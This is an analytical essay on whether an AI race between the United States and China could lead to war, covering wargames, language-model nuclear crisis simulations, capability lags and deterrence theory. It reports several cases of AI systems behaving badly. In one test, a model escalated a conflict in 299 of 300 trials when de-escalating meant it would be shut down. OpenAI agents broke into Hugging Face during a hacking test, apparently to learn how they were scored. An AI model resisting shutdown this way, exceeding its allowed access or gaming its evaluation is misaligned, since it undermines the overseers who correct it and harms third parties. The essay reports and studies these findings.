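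The American players therefore used trade controls against the rival's AI project. These gave them a way to slow China that was much less risky than bombing a data centre, whereas the volunteers with a single button had no such alternative. The danger of war in this session came from the moderator's judgement, so it is evidence of what an expert thinks China might do, not of what a Chinese team chose. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, drawing on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of the game, report that players often reached international agreements, though these were not always robust.

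*How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of playing a Chinese general in a game run by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The players, who included political staffers and China specialists, came to the brink of all-out war over Taiwan. The crisis comes from AI in weapons, and the game illustrates how an automated defensive system might make a crisis escalate beyond anyone's control. This is closer to Schelling's nervous players and false alarms than to a planned attack on a rival's laboratory.

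The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended in August that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, so CNAS evidently did not think earlier exercises had settled the question.

Even a well-designed exercise would probably exaggerate how ready officials are to act. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that war games push players towards action in a way that reality does not. Players who have set aside time for a game may be reluctant to spend it waiting. League and Dawson also complain that most games described as analytic lack enough runs and controls to support statistical conclusions.

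### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can use language models to run the same simulated crisis many times cheaply. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five early models in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in hard-to-predict ways. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Some of their written reasoning involved deterrence and striking first. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive.

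The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 crises between two fictional states, one with 1,944 nuclear warheads and the other with 347 warheads but a larger army.

In each turn, both players assess the situation, predict the opponent's move and announce what they intend to do. They then choose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and may do something other than what they announced. Actions at the nuclear level carry a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that makes them more extreme. Only the player who took the action knows that the escalation was accidental.

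Accounts of this study use its headline figure of 95 per cent for two different measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives it as the share of crises in which models threatened nuclear strikes, while League and Dawson give it as the share with tactical nuclear use. Payne's paper reports 95 per cent for both, but it counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike as tactical use, including two that are only threats to launch a strategic attack. The true share of games with nuclear use may therefore be lower. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once.

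Nuclear weapons also rarely made opponents back down. Payne lists 28 actions at or above the level of a limited strike that were followed by another turn, and the opponent de-escalated after only four. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

One scenario tested the fear of attack directly. Payne told the players that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. When Gemini played Claude, Claude pointed to gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini also de-escalated, and Claude eventually won. Claude's opening resembles Perroots's decision in 1983 not to respond to a worrying sign with an alert.

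### Deadlines and windows

GPT-5.2 always reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in games with a deadline, but did so only 17 per cent of the time in games without one. Against the other two models, it won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of its four games without one.

In one of these games, the players competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". Its position was much like that of the state in the earlier example that learns it is losing a winner-takes-all race.

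However, the effect came almost entirely from GPT-5.2. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war has a value of 1,000, its average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. Claude's rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell slightly. The games with deadlines also differed in their scenarios. Some concerned the survival of the regime or an imminent nuclear attack, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario.

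Payne also reports that models reasoned about closing windows of opportunity in every game between a rising and a declining power. This supports bargaining theory less than it seems to. Claude justified an early attack by citing the scenario's description of an opportunity that might not come again, so the idea of a window came from the instructions. Models playing rising powers also favored acting immediately as much as those playing declining powers, although a rising power would normally gain by waiting.

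The rules also reward escalation. The player who takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough gain wins the game. An all-out nuclear attack by one side does not end the game, and destroyed cities do not count against either player's score. A model that used nuclear weapons may therefore simply have been playing the game well.

### Why other tests give different answers

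League and Dawson simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, over an old border dispute. They expected the AI players to escalate and were surprised when the players did not. The players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only when Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

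This suggests that ambition mattered more than fear, since Red's new weapons should have alarmed Blue. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They do not know whether their results differed from Payne's because of the goals or because of the free-form moves. Other analysts blame the text that models learn from, which contains far more writing about coercion and nuclear war than about how crises calm down.

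The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses single questions instead of whole games. It has about 380,000 answers on nuclear policy from eight models. In the crisis questions, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose to use them most often, did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

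Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's comes from what each study counts. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and scenarios and from differences between the models.

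| Test | Format | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | 21 games, 30 possible actions each turn | Limited strike or higher-ranked action in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | A few games of each version, free-form moves | Nuclear use only after one side had an explicit goal |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions with five possible answers | Threat or use in 8–23% of answers, use in at most 1.9% |

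Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the question mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Fear may explain the increase, but the added text also introduced the idea of a nuclear strike, which may have prompted those choices.

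Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, informally tested newer models in November. In one scenario, the enemy is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and the only way to prevent it is a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy's side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 trials when it played the United States, but never struck the United States when it played China in an otherwise identical prompt. Claude Opus 5.5, a related model, did not show the same bias. The results of a simulation that uses real countries may therefore depend more on how a model treats their names than on the balance of power between them.

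Fitoussi also had models decide how to respond to a minor naval incident. All five always chose diplomacy over an escalation that would raise the risk of war to 10 per cent. When de-escalating meant that the model would be shut down that night, Grok escalated in 299 of 300 trials, while the others still chose diplomacy almost every time. The shutdown threat gave Grok a reason to escalate that was unrelated to fear of the enemy or gain for its country. Political leaders who expect to lose office can have a similar conflict of interest.

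Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that nobody should use war games with language models to guide policy without first making an auditable case that doing so is safe. One problem is that when a model also acts as referee, it can escalate the crisis by how it describes the result of an ambiguous move, even if neither player meant to escalate. Matlin thinks such games are better suited to finding faults in the models, which is sensible because the results depend so heavily on the instructions.

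### Whether retaliation would hold players back

People and models differed most clearly when nobody threatened them. In the button game, hardly anyone attacked an opponent who could not attack. In another of Fitoussi's games, Mistral's model annihilated a rival that was holding its position and making no threats. The rules partly explain the difference. In Fitoussi's game, striking scored better than peace if the other side did not strike, whereas the volunteers in the button game could only lose money by attacking a harmless opponent.

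Deterrence theory puts more weight on whether the victim can still retaliate, which these tests with language models did not isolate. Payne's two states had the same arsenals in every game. Even a full nuclear exchange destroyed only about 18 per cent of nuclear forces in a turn, before an adjustment for relative strength, so both sides could usually have hit back. But retaliation would have taken only simulated territory and troops from the attacker, with no separate penalty for the deaths of its citizens. The frequent escalation is therefore weak evidence that secure forces fail to deter.

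In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a game in which only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons. Using them destroys the other country and wins the game. Some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Fear of retaliation cannot explain the difference, because the other country has no way to retaliate.

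The button game could test retaliation more cleanly. Suppose a player who has lost 1,000 yen could pay 100 to take 1,000 from the attacker. A victim who cared only about money would not pay, so the threat would depend on victims wanting revenge. If half of all victims took revenge, pressing first would be worth 900 yen on average instead of 1,400. A player who would not take revenge should then wait unless an attack seemed more than 60 per cent likely, compared with 10 per cent in the original game. If people still pressed about half the time, it would suggest that secure retaliation calms frightened people less than the theory predicts.

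## The observed AI rivalry of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about four months behind the best publicly available American ones. Almost two years later China's best models were still only a few months behind, and one of them had briefly come close to the top. Neither government is publicly known to have attacked the other's AI projects in that time.

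### How large the leads are

Most estimates compare *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, with *closed* ones, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so commentators often treat the gap between them as the gap between the two countries.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and looks up when a closed model first reached it. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI bases its estimates in *Open-weight models* on its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one scale, and on a similar index for cyber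 skills. Two government bodies also run tests: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Source | Capability | Open-weight model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | Average of the best | About 3 months |
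| CAISI, April 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the best | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tests. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind overall, but on AISI's short cyber tasks it matched a closed model only five months older. Estimates also depend on when the lag is measured, because it grows daily until the follower releases something better. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The gap resets with every round of releases, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI*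 (2026) points out, so a single measurement is a poor guide to the trend.

A model can also be close overall but far behind in a skill that matters in a conflict. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when it came out in July. AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability that month and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

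### What the public figures leave out

Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company finishes a model and releases it four months later. Three months after that release, a Chinese company releases an equally good model that it finished a month before. The releases are three months apart, but the American company had the capability six months before the Chinese company.

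The open-weight gap can also make China look further behind than it is. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October, 12 days before anyone could download it, so by Raschka's method China was 52 days behind on that date, not 64. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on another index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Chinese companies may also have better models that they haven't released. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, which mostly reflects which models American companies choose to release with open weights.

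As a result, the two governments cannot assess each other's AI equally well. American officials can download China's best open models and examine how they work. Chinese officials can only query America's public models, and must guess what the private ones can do. China is therefore more likely than the United States to attack on mere suspicion, the danger Debs and Monteiro describe.

China is much further from parity in computing power. In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data and China 15 per cent, although the data covered only a fraction of the world's machines. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres, but such counts include small server halls and giant AI clusters alike. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026)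 attributes China's shortage to American export controls on chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

### Whether the leads might widen

A company whose models help to build their successors could pull ahead of its rivals. The best public evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

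METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). One possible reason for this lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean that some of the measured acceleration is not real (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

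AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. But a larger share of the work need not bring an equal gain in speed. If researchers spend half their time coding, instant coding would only double their pace. Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar argument about Anthropic, although some colleagues disagree.

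Faster progress widens a lead only if the follower cannot speed up too. Suppose two developers each gain 12 points a year on some index and the leader is 4 points ahead, a four-month lead. The leader then doubles its pace. If the follower never does, the gap after a year is 16 points, which would take the follower 16 months to cover. If the follower doubles its pace four months after the leader, the gap settles at 8 points, which is twice the original gap but still four months of progress at the new pace.

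The measured gaps between public models do not yet show the leaders pulling further ahead. Mozilla calculated from METR's data that the length of task open models can handle has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR compared Anthropic mainly with its own past and did not examine any Chinese developer from the inside, so nobody outside China knows whether Chinese research is speeding up as well.

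Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This is an ordinary precaution for a company with close competitors. Because of the redactions, a Chinese official who reads the assessment learns that an American company is speeding up, but not exactly how or how far it might go.

### Two one-sided advantages

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. AISI ranked the model's gain in cyber skills, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month, among the largest since it began testing. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead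 of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Anthropic kept models of this class restricted for only about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Later that month Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had already made the question of who should have access irrelevant. That was premature, since Kimi K3 fell far short of the American models in the government tests a month later. But by late October, Epoch AI had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

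China therefore had part of this ability about six months after Mythos Preview appeared. AISI cautioned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict how soon open models would match April's gains, so the hardest skills may take longer. For some months American organisations could probably find and repair weaknesses that their Chinese counterparts could not, and the same skill would have helped an American attacker. China is not known to have responded with force. Perhaps its leaders expected to catch up soon or did not think the model threatened anything vital.

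OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, and reported them to the US government. According to a summary by Digg, *The New York Times* reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

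In response to these announcements, Raschka calculated how far behind the open-weight models were. If a public American model made the discoveries, a lag of 93 days suggests that a Chinese one could repeat them by about March 2027. If an unreleased model made them, the companies would have more time. But a weakness is easier to look for once somebody has announced that it exists, and a spy could steal a written finding far more easily than a model. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

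Codebreaking is closer than most AI skills to what deterrence theorists fear, because an enemy who could forge or block the order to retaliate might hope to strike without being punished. Outsiders do not know whether the new findings are relevant to military systems.

### What governments have said and done

American officials say they want to stay ahead in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Bauschard quotes. In November 2026 President Trump told reporters that he did not mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

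Chinese leaders talk more about catching up and about access to AI. In April 2025, according to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should recognise where it lagged in AI and redouble its efforts. That July the prime minister, Li Qiang, warned at a conference in Shanghai that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. These statements fit a country that is behind but expects to catch up and can safely wait. But they are public statements, and a government that feared being shut out permanently might not say so.

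US policy is hard to reconcile with a belief that the leader in AI will dominate the world. The government restricts exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, but Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds. Analysts at CNAS warned that the decision threatened a key American advantage. The government also debated banning open-weight models and decided against it, as Mozilla reports. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a government review of powerful models that exempts open ones, including many from Chinese companies. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage within a year or two would probably not let its rival buy the means to catch up.

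China has also used trade as leverage. In October 2025 it tightened controls on exports of rare earths, which are needed to make chips and many weapons. After Trump and Xi met, it suspended the new rules for a year. As in the Intelligence Rising session, trade gave both sides an alternative to attacking.

### How closely matched firms behave

The closest race is between two American companies. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its index. Both models had come out that month. Companies this close have a reason to hurry. The big gains in cyber capability in April also came from both companies, within weeks of each other.

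Yet some companies have held models back. In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot limited what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do in cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). In the race models, evenly matched rivals abandon safety when the smallest lead decides the outcome. These companies evidently did not think a few weeks would decide it, or they feared what an unsafe release would do to their customers and their standing with regulators. The restraint is uneven, since the safeguards on the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests.

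Several developers' safety policies already include the idea that caution may depend on what rivals do. Amodei extends this idea to countries in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. By that rule, a three-month lead allows three months of delay in total, and the Americans would use it up the first time they paused. Better estimates of the lead would then affect how much safety work companies felt able to do.

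Followers also copy stronger models through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger one's answers, usually by sending it huge numbers of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal copy distilled from both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and the claim remains unconfirmed. Distillation helps a follower stay close, but it is a poor way to overtake because someone else must build the better model first.

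Disputes over theft have gone to court. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation.

No AI company is known to have deliberately attacked a rival, but some have accidentally broken into other companies' networks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic has disclosed similar break-ins (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Hugging Face could complain to an American company under American law, and California later sued OpenAI. If the agents had broken into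 a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

### Data centres in war and a false alarm at sea

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. The damage disrupted cloud services across the region. The strikes are good evidence that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of action. They are not evidence that a state would start a war to do so, because this war had started for other reasons and Iran was not competing with Amazon to build advanced AI.

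The nearest thing to a clash between the United States and China arose from an AI error in the spring of 2026. CNN first reported the incident, which Biddle's headline refers to, on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. According to Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called the operation off.

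All the published accounts, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), depend on CNN's four sources. Only one of those sources said the report "almost started a war", and boarding a merchant ship would not necessarily have led to one. But if CNN's account is right, the US military came close to using force against a nuclear power because of an error that one careful reading exposed.

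The incident resembles Schelling's radar operator who mistakes a seagull for a bomber, except that this warning looked reliable because it arrived in a familiar format. It had nothing to do with who was ahead in AI. Leaders who distrust everything may make the opposite error and ignore a true warning. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, as Defense One reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

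In this case the officials could check the claim about the ship's cargo against its manifest and the intercepts. A report that a rival laboratory was weeks away from superintelligence would be much harder to check in the time available, since even the laboratory's own researchers might disagree about it.

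## Expert assessments of whether an AI lead would be decisive and would provoke attack

No government has yet gained a lead in AI that clearly threatened a rival's nuclear forces, so experts have to assess the danger from how those forces work and how governments have behaved in the past. They disagree about whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence, and about whether a government would attack to stop a rival's lead or to protect its own. Even if an AI lead could not defeat deterrence, a government may attack because it believes otherwise.

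### How AI might defeat nuclear deterrence

A state that wanted to escape retaliation would have to stop its rival from launching nuclear weapons or stop them from arriving. AI might combine data from satellites and underwater microphones to find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, letting the attacker destroy them all at once. It might also design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues trace these worries to several sources, including Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). They also cite James Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), which warns that AI could create new threats to the systems that carry orders to nuclear forces.

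The case depends heavily on speed. States have usually found new ways to hide their weapons as detection improved, but they needed time. Suppose a state needs two years to move its submarines beyond the reach of a new detector, and starts as soon as its rival begins building one. If the rival needs five years, the submarines will be safe three years before the detector is ready. If superintelligence cuts the rival's time to six months, the submarines will be exposed for a year and a half.

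Mueller lists other capabilities that enthusiasts expect from AGI, including explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. Growth alone would not protect a country's cities from nuclear missiles, which is why the United States cannot safely invade North Korea despite being far richer. Political manipulation might, if it left the rival's leaders unwilling to retaliate.

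### Fearon's reply

Fearon makes the fullest case against these fears in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, first objecting that nobody can plan sensibly if AI might do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, and racing to be first would make little sense because people could not safely trust even their own government with such power.

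More limited threats have countermeasures, and each countermeasure gives the attacker another problem to solve:

| What AI might enable | Possible countermeasure | What the attacker would then need |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over a nuclear command system | Cut the system off from outside networks (an *air gap*) | A way to brainwash or blackmail the people who run it |
| Finding submarines anywhere in the oceans | Move them to large lakes | A way to hunt submarines in lakes |
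| Perfect missile defence | Smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance | A way to detect all such smuggling |
| Hijacking signals to missiles in flight | Program the targets before launch and send no more signals | A way to tamper with the missiles beforehand |

Fearon says he has no answer to AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he doubts that nuclear war would be among the five worst problems that country would then face.

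The attacker's main difficulty is that it needs complete success. Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers, and AI gives its rival a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the rival has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100. For a 95 per cent chance, it would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each launcher. Decoys make the task harder. If the state adds 900 decoys that look exactly like launchers, and the attacker has 500 warheads, about 50 real launchers survive.

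A commander can also choose where to send weapons by tossing a coin in private. No computer could predict the result, although one might detect the weapons once they move.

The attacker also could not test its plan, so thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together for the first time in a real attack. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it handles flights every day, but a disarming strike happens once. AI could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody had been able to check. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success. In one respect, the example of the 100 launchers understates the attacker's risk, because the attacker's errors might not be independent. A single wrong assumption about how submarines hide could let many of them survive.

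States can also find new ways to deliver their bombs. Russia's worries about American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater. States could plausibly smuggle bombs too. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack Russian airfields in June 2025.

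Hacking a command system might disable it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. Air-gapped systems can still be hacked, as happened when Stuxnet infected Iran's Natanz plant, which was not connected to the internet. But Stuxnet could wear out centrifuges over months and succeed even though most of them survived, while a first strike would have to disable nearly everything at once.

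Fearon adds that an idea for a weapon has no military effect until factories have built the weapon and soldiers have learned to use it. A lead of a few months, like the American one in 2026, is shorter than the years a navy normally needs to deploy new sensors. AI might reduce that time, but it would have to speed up work in factories and shipyards as well as in software.

### What no computer could work out

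In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), on which Fearon draws, Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that no computer, however advanced, could do some of the calculations behind a disarming strike. His argument comes from theoretical computer science. The main obstacle is *sensor fusion*, combining readings from many sensors into one picture.

Suppose three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, and an AI must work out which readings come from the same object. There are about 6 followed by 36 zeros possible combinations. A computer can use shortcuts instead of checking each one, but no known method guarantees the best match in a reasonable time as the number of objects grows. A defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys, because each one multiplies the number of combinations.

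Such results usually concern perfect answers to the hardest cases. Real submarines might present easier cases, and a nearly correct picture is good enough for many military purposes, though not for an attacker who must destroy every launcher. Geist's argument is therefore stronger against a perfect first strike than against one that leaves the victim with a few weapons.

### Crises as auctions

If nuclear deterrence survives, a country with better AI could still try to use its superiority in a crisis. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

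Suppose two states want the same island, which is worth 10 to the stronger state and 50 to the weaker one. Each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The stronger state will accept a risk of war of up to about 1 per cent to get the island, while the weaker one will accept almost 5 per cent. The weaker state can therefore get the island by taking a risk that the stronger one won't accept, even if it would lose every battle. By this reasoning, AI that wins battles gives a country little power to coerce a nuclear-armed rival over something the rival cares about more.

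But partial protection could let the stronger state accept more risk than the weaker one. If AI cut the stronger state's expected losses in a nuclear war from 1,000 to 100, it would accept a risk of war of about 9 per cent, which could be more than the weaker state would accept. Its losses would still be ten times the value of the island, so it would have no reason to start a war deliberately. This fits Kroenig's finding that the side with more nuclear weapons tended to get its way in crises. AI could therefore be useful for coercion without making a perfect first strike possible, and Fearon's argument is less reassuring about such partial gains.

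### What the reply concedes

Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the target's forces stayed the same, but the target would probably adapt them. Fearon also doubts that many leaders would attack just because their odds had improved. The more likely danger is a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, as Schelling described.

Some of the countermeasures are themselves dangerous. A nuclear bomb hidden in a rival's city might go off by accident, and if the rival found it, that could start the war the bomb was meant to deter. Missiles that accept no signals after launch cannot be called off. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states losing ground might let AI decide when to launch, and they cite a Soviet precedent, the "dead hand" system for automating the decision to retaliate. Such a system might deter a strike on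 a country's leaders, but it would also remove a person like Perroots, who chose not to raise the alert level in 1983.

A lead could also matter in a limited conventional war. The first country to use AI for targeting might seize territory that its rival did not think worth risking nuclear war over. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan that began by disabling American forces in the Western Pacific. If both sides had the technology, it would probably favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. Hacked computer systems might also discourage attacks, because commanders could not be sure that a complicated operation would work.

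Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat can be likely even when it is hard to conceive of, just as viruses killed people who knew nothing about them. They are responding to Fearon, who doubts the value of trying to define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. They suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how human beings could defeat them.

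This is a fair reason not to treat Fearon's list of countermeasures as complete. But the leader would have much the same problem as its rival. Its government would have to risk its own cities on a plan it could not test and perhaps not understand, proposed by a system that might not share its aims. Fearon's case is strong for the next few years, when AI will have to work through ordinary sensors, missiles and factories, but weaker for a superintelligence that could invent and build its own.

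### Whether a rival would attack

An AI race would lead to an attack only if leaders first gained a motive to use force and then decided that force was worth the risk. As Mueller observes, people discussing AI often focus on the motive and neglect the decision.

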